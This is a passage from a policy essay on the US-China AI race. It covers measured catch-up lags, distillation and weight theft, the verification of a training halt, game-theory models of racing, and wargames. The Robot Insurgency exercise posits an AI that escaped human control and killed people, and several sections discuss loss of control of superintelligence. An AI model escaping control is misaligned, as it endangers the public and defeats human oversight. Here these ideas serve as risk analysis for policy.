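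Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a similar index and measures the lag in days. For each date, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day on which the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 on 18 November, so the lag on 20 April was about five months. It then grew by a day each day until a better Chinese model came out. A lag measured just after a big Chinese release will therefore look short, which is one reason to distrust the headlines about Kimi K3.

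The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI's figure of four months for open-weight models uses a generous rule, which counts a model as caught up if it beats the older leader in at least 5% of statistical resamplings of the scores. If the model's best-estimate score has to be higher than the leader's, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 index points, and Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which gives a rougher estimate of about seven months.

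These methods all measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. To know how long its lead will last, a government needs to estimate when the follower will reach the leader's present level. scaling01 estimated this for Mythos Preview by extending the trends of two Chinese companies, Moonshot and Z.ai. The central estimate for each was just under nine months, while the trend for China as a whole gave eleven months. The forecasting group Sentinel gave a 73% chance that by March 2027 a Chinese model would match Fable 5, a public Anthropic model from June 2026 that scores close to Mythos Preview. If progress is speeding up or the follower is on a slower trend, the backward-looking methods understate how long a lead will last.

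Percentage estimates of China's gap with the US are even less informative, because nobody can convert them into months without knowing how hard the tests were. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). Stanford's AI Index had put it at 2.7% in April, as Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) reports, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives about 3% for October. The difficulty of the test can greatly change the gap. For example, in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics contest, but scored 44% and 78% respectively on a private test of moving software from one programming language to another.

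Benchmarks are more likely to understate the lag than to overstate it. Developers tune their models for public tests, and Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private ones. Companies also choose which results to publish, and none of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported for Kimi K3 tested cyber skill. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and tests that give each model the same amount of computation ignore differences in price. A run on AISI's range cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could therefore make about 70 attempts with the weaker model for the price of one with Opus 4.5, but this helps only if the weaker model can sometimes do every step.

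### How followers catch up

Published research saves a follower from rediscovering a method. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It kept the details secret, but DeepSeek built a comparable model within about four months and published its method, which every other company could then use. Knowing that an approach works also helps a follower, because it can avoid trying approaches that fail.

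Another route is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to scaling01, Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation attempts to Chinese companies, though nobody outside those companies knows how much it helped them. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at cyber attack than at coding. A plausible reason is that American models refuse many cyber requests and so provide few examples to copy.

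Stealing a model's weights would be faster than either, because the thief gets the finished model. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum put AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only the top level can withstand a major effort by a capable state. They doubt that any quick fix could raise the companies to level four. People also carry knowledge between companies. Tencent, for example, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI in 2025 and made him its chief AI scientist.

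Training a model to a given level also takes less computation over time. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations in 2023. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher 21 months later with an estimated 3.3 × 10^24, less than a sixth as many. If DeepSeek trained on the outputs of other companies' models, some of this reduction may have come from the computation used to build those models, which the estimate doesn't count.

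A leader would struggle to block all these routes by acting against one rival. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three leading American companies and a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese ones.

### What slows them down

Most of these routes depend on the leader publishing its methods or selling access to its models, and it can stop doing both. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, selected partners got it in April, and the public got Fable 5 in June, about three and a half months after the staff's access began. Followers could not train on a model's outputs without access to it, and a lag measured from public release dates leaves out those months. scaling01 suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back stronger models when Kimi K3 appeared, which would have made China look closer than it was.

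The measured lag therefore applies to a leader that sells its best work to almost anyone. A government that moved frontier research into secure facilities and released nothing might keep its lead longer. But it would lose the revenue that funds the research and would still have to guard against spies.

The United States could keep an advantage in chips even after China's models catch up. Export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy, which slows training and also limits how many copies of a finished model they can run. If China had an equally good model but a fifth as many chips of the same quality, it could run only a fifth as many copies. In Amodei's picture of AI as a population of geniuses in a data centre, the United States would have five times as many geniuses. The sceptic's figures of four to nine months do not include this advantage. It could last as long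 as the shortage of chips, and a halt on training would not remove it.

### How large a lead has to be

Even a lasting lead may be too small to be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. People who want to race to AGI seem to assume that some level N gives its owner a decisive strategic advantage over everyone below it, including a rival at level N − 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it at least as plausible that no single step does this. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. If so, reaching a particular level first achieves little, and the leader has to get far ahead and stay there.

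The current lag looks more like one step than fifteen. A six-month lead equals about 7 points on Epoch AI's index, slightly less than the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. By scaling01's figures, the length of software engineering task that the best models can complete doubles about every four months, so it multiplies by about 2.8 in six months. An army whose planning software could handle tasks 2.8 times as long would have a real advantage, but that alone seems unlikely to let it disarm a nuclear power.

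Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument is weaker for a single contest. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on AISI's hardened network and GPT-6 Astra succeeded, and a government with a narrow aim might need only one such step. Their argument therefore counts heavily against a decisive advantage but much less against a significant one.

### Could a small lead grow?

Automated AI research is the most serious objection to taking comfort in short lags. Suppose a model at the halt threshold triples the speed of research, and in a race the leader reaches the threshold six months before its rival. By the time the rival reaches it, the leader has made progress that would ordinarily take 18 months. The rival's research then speeds up too. If it follows the same path, it stays six months behind, but the gap in capability keeps growing for as long as research keeps accelerating. Amodei's comparison of swordsmen with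 Marines required a lag of three years. With research at six times the old speed, a lag of six months would produce the same gap.

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. So a six-month lag now represents nearly twice as large a gap in capability as it did in 2023.

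Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this possibility, citing an argument from Brundage and Werner that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, which makes it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. But better training algorithms might overcome those limits, and each generation of AI could then find better algorithms for the next. Nobody has enough evidence to tell whether each round of improvement makes the next easier or harder. Researchers also need chips to test their ideas, so three times as much intellectual labour may produce much less than three times as much progress, in which case an advantage in chips would matter even more.

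A lead can also grow without AI that improves itself. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) simulates competition between a leader and a follower in AGI under a very wide range of assumptions. It defines decisive economic advantage as a gap that widens over time and leaves the follower less and less able to contest the leader's position. In some simulations, the lead erodes because technology spreads and capital can move only slowly. In the others, feedback passes a critical strength and even a modest early lead grows into extreme dominance. Companies can create this feedback by using data from the AI they deploy to improve the next model, and by spending their profits on infrastructure that rivals cannot match.

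A simple calculation shows why there is a critical strength of feedback above which a lead grows. If feedback adds a share f to the lead each year and imitation removes a share d, the lead is multiplied by 1 + f − d each year. With d at 40% and f at 30%, a lead of 10% shrinks to 3.5% in ten years. With f at 50%, it grows to 26%. A modest change in f therefore determines whether the leader pulls away, and economists cannot yet measure f for AGI. The RAND study identifies what would have to be true for a lead to last, but does not forecast that it will.

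It implies that the follower should act early, because intervening while the gap is small brings much higher returns. A ban on frontier training would largely break the first kind of feedback, because companies could no longer turn their data into a better frontier model. It would leave the second in place, since a leader could still earn money from existing models and spend it on factories and power stations. But economic dominance takes years to build up and, as the Russian case suggests, does not by itself let a state dictate to a nuclear power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) offers a broader framework for how Washington or Beijing might gain or lose geopolitical influence as AGI develops.

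### What a halt changes

All the measured lags come from a race in which the follower keeps training. Under a halt, the follower has stopped. If the leader secretly resumes, the follower doesn't start to catch up until it has discovered the violation and got its own programme running again. The defector's lead at that moment is roughly

*lead = remaining lag + detection time + restart time.*

The remaining lag is the distance between the two sides when the halt began. Suppose it is six months, that discovering the violation takes nine months, and that reassembling the chips and staff for frontier training takes another three. The leader would then be 18 months ahead, three times as far as in a race. That is probably too high, because a defector can use only the chips and staff it can conceal. Suppose instead that it works at half speed until someone exposes it and at full speed afterwards.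 The table gives the resulting lead in months of progress at the pace before the halt. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Situation | Calculation | Defector's lead |
|---|---|---|
| No halt, both sides keep training | 6 | 6 months (the leader's) |
| Leader defects at full speed | 6 + 9 + 3 | 18 months |
| Leader defects at half speed until exposed | 6 + 4.5 + 3 | 13.5 months |
| The same, but with exposure after two months and a restart in one | 6 + 1 + 1 | 8 months |
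| Follower defects at half speed until exposed | −6 + 4.5 + 3 | 1.5 months |

This seriously weakens the sceptical case. A short catch-up lag suggests that racing yields little advantage, but cheating during a halt could yield more. A halt could also let a follower overtake a leader it would otherwise have stayed behind. Automated research makes the lead longer. If the threshold model triples the speed of research, the 7.5 months of extra progress in the third row become 22.5, and the lead becomes 28.5 months.

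A state that kept to the halt would also lose its usual ways of catching up quickly, since a hidden programme publishes no papers and sells no access to its models. Theft would remain possible, and a state that discovered a violation might do more than restart its own training. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect states that face domination to consider sabotage, or even missile strikes on data centres. The violator would also have to supply its new model to its armed forces, and any use of it might reveal the programme.

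Whoever writes the agreement can partly control detection and restart times, but not the remaining lag. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a second processor that could prove to other states what the chip was doing. Inspectors would oversee the factories, track the chips and take apart about one in every thousand. If a state slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, the inspectors would have a 63% chance of picking at least one (1 − 0.999^1000). With 10,000 chips, the chance would be more than 99.99%. Large training runs need many chips, which makes cheating easier to detect. Sampling at the factory would not find chips that a state had hidden before the agreement, so Aarne and Petrie rely on registries and intelligence agencies to find those. Their processor is also still a proposal.

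States could restart faster by keeping chips and staff ready, but the same reserve would help a defector start. Finke's proposal for lawful withdrawal on four months' notice would deal with states that leave the halt openly. A rival that needs three months to restart would be ready before the withdrawal took effect, so the leader would keep only its original six-month lead. The size of the lead also affects how strongly each side is tempted to defect, which researchers study with game models.

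### Four years of atomic monopoly

The United States had a much longer lead with the atomic bomb, a much more destructive technology than AI. It tested its first bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested one 49 months later, in August 1949. Soviet scientists caught up in some of the same ways that AI companies do. The American government published an official account of its project in August 1945, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the project, passed on the bomb's design, and the first Soviet device was a close copy. A shortage of uranium held the Soviet scientists back, much as a shortage of chips holds back Chinese AI companies.

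The United States gained little politically from its monopoly on the atomic bomb, considering that it lasted four years. The bomb helped to end the war with Japan, though historians disagree about how much. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference in London hoping the bomb would give him leverage with the Soviets, and came home without an agreement. The Soviet Union rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy, backed a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and blockaded West Berlin that June. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but an airlift of food and coal defeated the blockade. The monopoly may have deterred an invasion of Western Europe and given Western governments the confidence to found NATO, which would be a considerable benefit, but nobody can show that the Soviets would otherwise have attacked.

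The gain was small partly because the United States had few bombs, about 13 in mid-1947 and 50 a year later. The Soviet army could also have overrun much of Western Europe in reply to an attack, and American leaders were unwilling to start another war to keep their monopoly. The limit on numbers might not hold for AI, because a state can copy a finished model onto every suitable chip it owns, while each bomb needed its own plutonium. But factories would still have to build any drones or interceptors the model designed. Unwillingness to start a war depends on who is in charge, and a different government with the same lead might have used it.

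American officials also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, suggested that the Soviets might need 20 years. The project's scientific administrators, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had expected three or four. In July 1949, a month before the Soviet test, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb.

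## What game models say about real and believed advantage

A lead threatens a halt only if it changes what governments decide to do. Game theorists study such decisions by assigning each outcome a payoff, a number for how much a player values it, and working out each player's best choice given the other's. A pair of choices is an equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice. Nobody has measured the payoffs of an AI race, so the numbers in these models illustrate the reasoning and don't predict what any government will do.

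### When racing is the best choice

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose once, without seeing the other's choice. Each can develop AGI at a normal pace or race by putting less effort into reducing risks. One country gets AGI first and receives a payoff of A. The other gets it later and receives a smaller payoff, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one races, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below 50%. If either races, both lose c, which represents shared dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war.

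Suppose the rival holds back. A country that also holds back expects 0.5A + 0.5B, and a country that races expects (1 − x)A + xB − c. Subtracting the first from the second shows that racing is better when

*(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.*

The left side is the extra chance of being first times the value of being first. If the rival is already racing, a country incurs c whether or not it races, so c drops out of the comparison and racing is better whenever A is larger than B.

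When the condition holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does best to race no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if both held back. When c is larger than the left side, they are in a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both race and one, which both prefer, in which both hold back.

The table gives one country's payoffs when x = 0.2 and c = 1.

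| What happens | A = 10, B = 4 | A = 8, B = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival holds back | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Both hold back | 7 | 7 |
| Both race | 6 | 6 |
| It holds back and the rival races | 4.2 | 5.4 |

In the middle column, the left side of the condition is 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, more than c. A country does better by racing than by holding back, whether its rival holds back (7.8 against 7) or races (6 against 4.2). In the right-hand column, the same product falls to 0.6. Mutual restraint is now stable, because a country that broke it would get 6.6 instead of 7. But mutual racing is also stable, because a country that stopped alone would get 5.4 instead of 6.

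The sceptic's arguments imply a smaller A − B, because slow adoption and adapting defenders lower A and fast catch-up raises B. With x and c at these values, mutual restraint becomes stable once the gap falls below about 3.3. However, slow adoption narrows the gap only if it lowers A by more than it lowers B. Both payoffs also include economic gains, which could be large enough to motivate a race even if the sceptic is right about military advantage.

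A smaller gap also reduces how much the countries have to trust each other. The payoffs in the coordination game imply that a government should hold back if the probability that its rival will hold back is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. This threshold is 60% in the right-hand column, and it would be 30% if the gap halved again, from 2 to 1.

### Stopping is harder than slowing down

In this model someone always builds AGI, and restraint only means building it more carefully. Under a halt, a complying country stops building it, so x would be close to 0 if its rival cheated. Setting x to 0 in the second example raises the left side of the condition from 0.6 to 1. That equals c, so a country would gain as much from racing as from holding back. Detecting the cheating quickly and restarting quickly would raise x.

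Abraham and colleagues also consider a race over many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and countries earn interim returns until it does. If each country keeps to one pace throughout, mutual restraint is stable when

*((1 − p)/p) × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < R,*

where p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round, and R is how much more a country earns per round by holding back than by racing alone. With A = 10 and B = 4, the term in square brackets is 0.8. If p is 90%, R has to be only 0.09, but if p is 10%, it has to be 7.2. Restraint is therefore hardest when AGI may be one round away, which is another argument for a low halt threshold. Countries can also threaten to race forever after a violation, but this deters little if the violation itself might produce AGI.

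A 2026 forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, models the choice of whether to build superintelligence, which is closer to a halt. If neither side builds it, both get zero. If the winner of a race loses control of its AI, both suffer the same disaster. When one side has stopped, the other does best to stop too if the chance of disaster is greater than W/(W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is how bad the disaster would be. For example, if the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, stopping is the better choice when the chance of disaster is above 10%.

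This formula doesn't include the harm from losing, so fast catch-up reduces the temptation to break a halt only if it makes winning less valuable. Making defeat less harmful does, however, reduce the fear that a rival is cheating. Suppose winning is worth 10, disaster is worth -100 and the chance of disaster is 15%. If losing is worth -10, a government has to be at least 57% sure that its rival has stopped for stopping to be its best choice. If losing is worth -2, it has to be at least 44% sure.

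In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a race in which one state can be ahead of the other. They assume that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and calculate how bad the catastrophe must be, compared with the value of winning safely, before states prefer to pause. By their formulas, if two equally capable states are in a fairly predictable race and the winner takes everything, a mutual pause is stable once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the threshold falls to 0.8 times. For a state to pause even while its rival races, catastrophe must be 8.9 times as bad as a safe win is good, or 5.9 times with the smaller advantage.

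A capability gap gives the laggard more reason than the leader to break a mutual pause. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both pause, it gains nothing by breaking the pause, however mild a catastrophe would be. The laggard will keep to the pause only if a catastrophe would be at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, because racing may be its only chance to overtake. But the leader keeps to the pause partly because it will probably still win afterward. A halt with no end date would deny it that win, so this result does not show that a leader would accept one.

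### If only one side changes its mind

All the calculations so far use the same estimates of the prize for both countries. Abraham and colleagues leave differing perceptions to future work, and the following extension of their model is not in their report.

Suppose both countries believe that A = 10 and B = 4, and new evidence persuades one of them that A = 8 and B = 6. The other country still does best by racing, whatever its rival does. The persuaded country can see this and expects 6 from racing but 5.4 from holding back, so it races too, and the outcome is the same as before. If it wrongly assumes that its rival has also changed its mind, it holds back alone and gets 5.4 if the new estimates are right, or 4.2 if the old ones are. Even if both countries are persuaded, each does better by holding back only if it is more than 60% sure that the other will too, so each needs to know what the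 other now believes.

A false belief about a rival's plans can have the same effect as a false belief about the prize. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the case for racing assumes that some other actor is racing or is likely to. If no rival plans to build AGI quickly, there is no urgent need to build it first.

Doubting that the prize is large may not be enough either. A government that is unsure which pair of payoffs is right should race if it gives the larger gap more than a one-in-three chance, because the expected value of A − B is then above 3.3. If the larger prize is a decisive advantage, worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser, a 1.4% chance is enough to justify racing. This is a serious difficulty for the sceptic, because evidence from Iran or from cyber tests can lower a government's estimate of the likely advantage but can hardly show that the chance of an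 extreme one is below 1%.

Governments choose based on the military advantage they believe AI would give, but the results depend on the real advantage. The next table assumes that both countries share a belief and uses the same two pairs of payoffs.

| Both believe the gap is | The gap is really | What they do | What each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | Race | 6 |
| Large | Small | Race | 6, although restraint would have been stable and worth 7 |
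| Small | Small | Hold back if they trust each other | 7, or 6 if they race |
| Small | Large | Hold back if they trust each other | 7, until one of them learns the truth |

In the second row, both countries lose by exaggerating the prize, which is the sceptic's case for correcting beliefs. How well this row describes the world depends on what leaders believe, and exercises and official statements reveal that only partly.

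In the last row, both countries benefit from underestimating the prize, but their restraint lasts only until one of them gets better evidence. The first to learn the truth can get 7.8 by racing, while its rival gets 4.2. The country with the best models will probably learn first, since it can test what they do. Even governments that accept the sceptical case would therefore want verification.

### Whether a greater danger restrains anyone

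Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a worse catastrophe would not deter states that are already racing. The catastrophe would harm everyone, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a state compares deploying AGI first with waiting for its rival to do so. It also cancels out in Abraham and colleagues' RAND model when the rival is already racing. The two models reach different conclusions because countries in the RAND model choose before the race begins, when restraint on both sides can still prevent the harm.

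Tan describes a "suicide region", a set of conditions under which rational states deploy AGI even though they expect to end up worse off. A larger catastrophe widens this region, and he expects that smaller disasters along the way would not stop the race. But he assumes that the second mover gets almost nothing, which sceptics dispute. He also calculates that the region disappears if the winner has to share enough of the prize. If the second mover caught up quickly, that would have some of the same effect without an agreement.

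Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage. In Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, they argue that this premise, which motivates the race, also makes it extremely dangerous, for three reasons:

- A rival that fears for its nuclear deterrent has reason to attack the project before it is finished, unless it can keep up by stealing the model, and then the leader has gained little.
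- Only a very rapid jump in capability would give a decisive advantage, since rivals could match gradual progress. A rapid jump also leaves the least time to work out how to control the system.
- A system that could defeat every foreign army would give the few people who controlled it enormous power over their own country.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, their name for the coordination game. Each state would rather hold back if the other does, and the more dangerous a race would be, the less certain each has to be that the other will hold back. Katzke and Futerman therefore think verification could be "far from perfect" and still work.

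One of their examples suggests a stricter standard. In it, the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the United States doesn't. The United States considers Chinese superintelligence as disastrous as losing control, so it goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would also hold back. Adding the risks of war and domestic tyranny to the 10% would lower the certainty required, but nobody can confidently estimate by how much.

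Their argument also complicates the sceptic's. The examples from the RAND model hold c fixed while A − B shrinks, but the two may be linked. If governments saw evidence that superintelligence would give little military advantage, they might also think it less dangerous, and a rival would have less reason to start a war to prevent it. A smaller advantage would then favour restraint less than the examples suggest. Other dangers, such as an engineered pandemic, need not shrink with the advantage.

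Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, models the United States and China as players who can sabotage each other. Mutual cooperation produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Matters get worse when the model adds "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike. Even without the wonder weapons, which a sceptic might doubt, the players face a prisoner's dilemma. Root finds that cooperation on nonproliferation may become possible once the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time.

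### When knowing more makes a race riskier

Governments can learn how close their rivals are as well as how large the prize is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models an AI race in which each team has a random level of capability and decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and a disaster is more likely the less safety it has kept. Enmity measures how much a team minds a rival's safe success, from 0 if it doesn't mind at all to 1 if it considers that success as bad as a disaster.

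Consider two teams with an enmity of 1, where capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by abandoning all safety. The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster:

- 0% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own
- 33% if each team knows only its own
- 42% if every team knows everyone's

Teams that know they are close in capability cut corners on safety to get ahead. Disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Knowing everyone's capability can be more or less dangerous than knowing only one's own. For example, if enmity is 0.5 and capability varies by only half as much as a team could gain by abandoning safety, the chance of disaster is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

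In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck to this model. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. Public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when the race is highly decisive. When luck matters more, public knowledge reduces the danger overall, because states that learn they are far apart compete less. They give the example of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the United States rapidly built up its own.

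Neither model implies that evidence of a small prize is dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain that enmity partly reflects what the technology is worth, and that even bitter rivals would not sacrifice much safety for a slightly better fighter jet. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the chance of disaster from 42% to 23%. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that a state that does not see the race as decisive might still cut corners because it thinks its rival does. This is another reason to make sure both sides see the same evidence.

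In practice, one piece of evidence can carry both kinds of information. From a report that China is four months behind, American officials can learn that their lead will not last, which should make racing less attractive. They can also learn that the race is close, which may make them more willing to take risks. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, a laggard facing a moderately hostile competitor uses a dangerous technology only if it catches up with the leader. Fast catch-up may therefore both reduce the prize and lead the laggard to start taking risks.

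### What two identical players leave out

Abraham and colleagues assume that each government sets the pace and its companies follow. But a company might profit from a successor model that gave its country no military advantage, and would then have reason to lobby against a halt or move its work elsewhere. Governments also have rivals at home. Roussel and colleagues give the example of an American ruling party, which faces a presidential election every four years and may make short-term choices that hurt the country in the long run.

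A game model in which states can only race or hold back is also too simple. A government might comply with most of a halt while running a small secret project, or train an AI system just below the limit and dispute how inspectors measured it. The threat to resume racing is too drastic for violations like these, and a rival might tolerate several before acting. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third option to their model, in which a state continues development with more attention to safety, but they expect this option to be rational only in very specific circumstances.

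Adding more countries usually makes restraint harder. Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know nothing about capabilities gives a 60% chance of disaster with five teams in the case where it gives no chance with two. More countries also make it harder to be confident that everyone is holding back. Suppose a government will hold back only if it is at least 60% sure that nobody else is racing. Being 85% sure of each rival is more than enough if there is only one, but with four that decide independently, it leaves only a 52% chance that all of them are holding back (0.85^4 ≈ 0.52). A halt would be easier to keep if only two countries had enough chips to break it.

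## What exercises and official statements reveal about belief

Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues that the risk of war over AGI depends less on what the technology can do than on what leaders expect of it. His chapter in the September 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues is about preventive attack, in which a state strikes a rival's AI programme because it fears being left far behind. The same reasoning applies to a halt, because the new model doesn't yet exist when a government has to decide whether to cheat. The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues also depends on the perceived benefits of being first.

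Stated this broadly, Mueller's claim is hard to dispute, because people always act on what they believe. It matters only if informed people disagree about AGI's value and act differently as a result. If every leader drew the same correct conclusion from the same evidence, measuring the real advantage would be enough to predict what they would do. The claim would gain support if people who heard the same briefing expected different things of AGI and chose different policies.

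### Two hours as a presidential adviser

RAND has been running exercises of this kind, called Day After AGI. In about a year, its staff ran 52 of them using nine scenarios, including Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency. Rich Girven of RAND says participants spent more than 1,400 hours on them in total, which works out to about 13 people per two-hour run.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on the Robot Insurgency exercise, describes the format. Between 10 and 16 people play the president's senior security advisers in a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. An expert briefs them, they discuss what to recommend, and then the crisis changes, usually for the worse. A notetaker records the discussion, and RAND analysts later identify the judgements on which the discussion depended.

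Two Moonshots, which RAND ran six times, is the scenario most relevant to military advantage. In it, intelligence agencies report that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. A leading American company then announces that it has reached what it considers AGI and asks the government for support.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report in *Infinite Potential* that exercise participants who thought AGI would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would mean bypassing the government's usual procedures. Participants' views on this advantage also affected how seriously they considered measures that would help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China.

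This is what Mueller's claim predicts, but the exercise can't show that the belief caused the choice. Someone who already distrusts China may both expect AGI to be a powerful weapon and prefer aggressive policies. RAND could test this by briefing some groups on Fearon's arguments and others on Aschenbrenner's, then comparing their recommendations. The scenario also contained no halt, so nobody had to decide whether to break one.

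The participants were less certain about the benefit of getting AGI first than most public talk of a race would suggest, and at least some did not arrive convinced that it would give a decisive advantage. They debated how exactly a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States, and wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether a first-mover advantage would last.

Robot Insurgency gives a clearer example of belief driving policy, though the belief was about who carried out an attack rather than whether AI gives a military advantage. In its first half, a cyber attack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. Participants considered the attack an act of war if China was responsible, and in that case they wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan. If an AI that had escaped human control was responsible,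 they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. They thought these two responses were incompatible, even though the damage was the same in both cases.

### Who was in the room

Robot Insurgency had 50 participants in four groups. Only 17 were current or former government officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. RAND looked for officials whose offices dealt with AI or who had shown an interest in it, and they may take AGI more seriously than a typical cabinet member. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger group, with 119 participants in ten runs of a scenario about an AI-designed virus. But adding participants doesn't change the fact that people in a two-hour exercise don't have to face voters, generals or a real Chinese response.

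The advisers in these scenarios are American, as were the departments that RAND invited for Robot Insurgency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises that used the same method to give senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France practice in dealing with emerging AI risks. An exercise with Chinese officials would be the most useful, but they would be unlikely to speak freely in front of an American research organisation with close ties to the Pentagon.

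Other games let players take the rival's side. In the board game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". The designers told Axios that this concern had been rising. However, a game's designers decide what its AI can do. If players attack because the rules make the leader's AI overwhelming, we learn little about what they expect in reality.

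The US Army's exercises are also limited evidence of what it expects. In May 2026, executives from 14 technology companies joined US Cyber Command in a wargame set during an Indo-Pacific crisis in 2027. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the enemy used AI to launch repeated cyber attacks that adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. The Army's principal cyber adviser, Brandon Pugh, suggested afterwards that commanders might accept less human involvement in wartime than in peacetime. The Army evidently takes the threat seriously enough to rehearse for it, but planners choose dire scenarios on purpose, so the exercise doesn't show how likely they think this one is.

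### What Americans say about the race

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In September 2026 President Trump wrote a burst of posts about winning the AI race (Leavy, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*). Defense Secretary Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force. *When AI runs the operations* (Kraprayoon and Ee) reports that the White House promised in its March 2026 cyber strategy to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for network defence and disruption.

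These statements are compatible with very different beliefs. A government would adopt AI agents for network defence even if it thought them merely useful, whereas references to a second Manhattan Project suggest a belief that AGI would be at least as significant as the atomic bomb. Some specialists treat the question as open. In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a speaker urges the government to experiment with AI and look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon", which suggests that the government has not yet found one.

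Actions that require a government to give something up are better evidence of what it believes. The United States has given up a great deal of revenue by restricting chip exports to China, which suggests that officials consider AI important to military power. But in December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. He probably would not have done this if he were convinced that AI would soon decide the balance of power. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep Chinese companies dependent on American technology, so the decision shows at most that Trump did not think the danger outweighed every other consideration.

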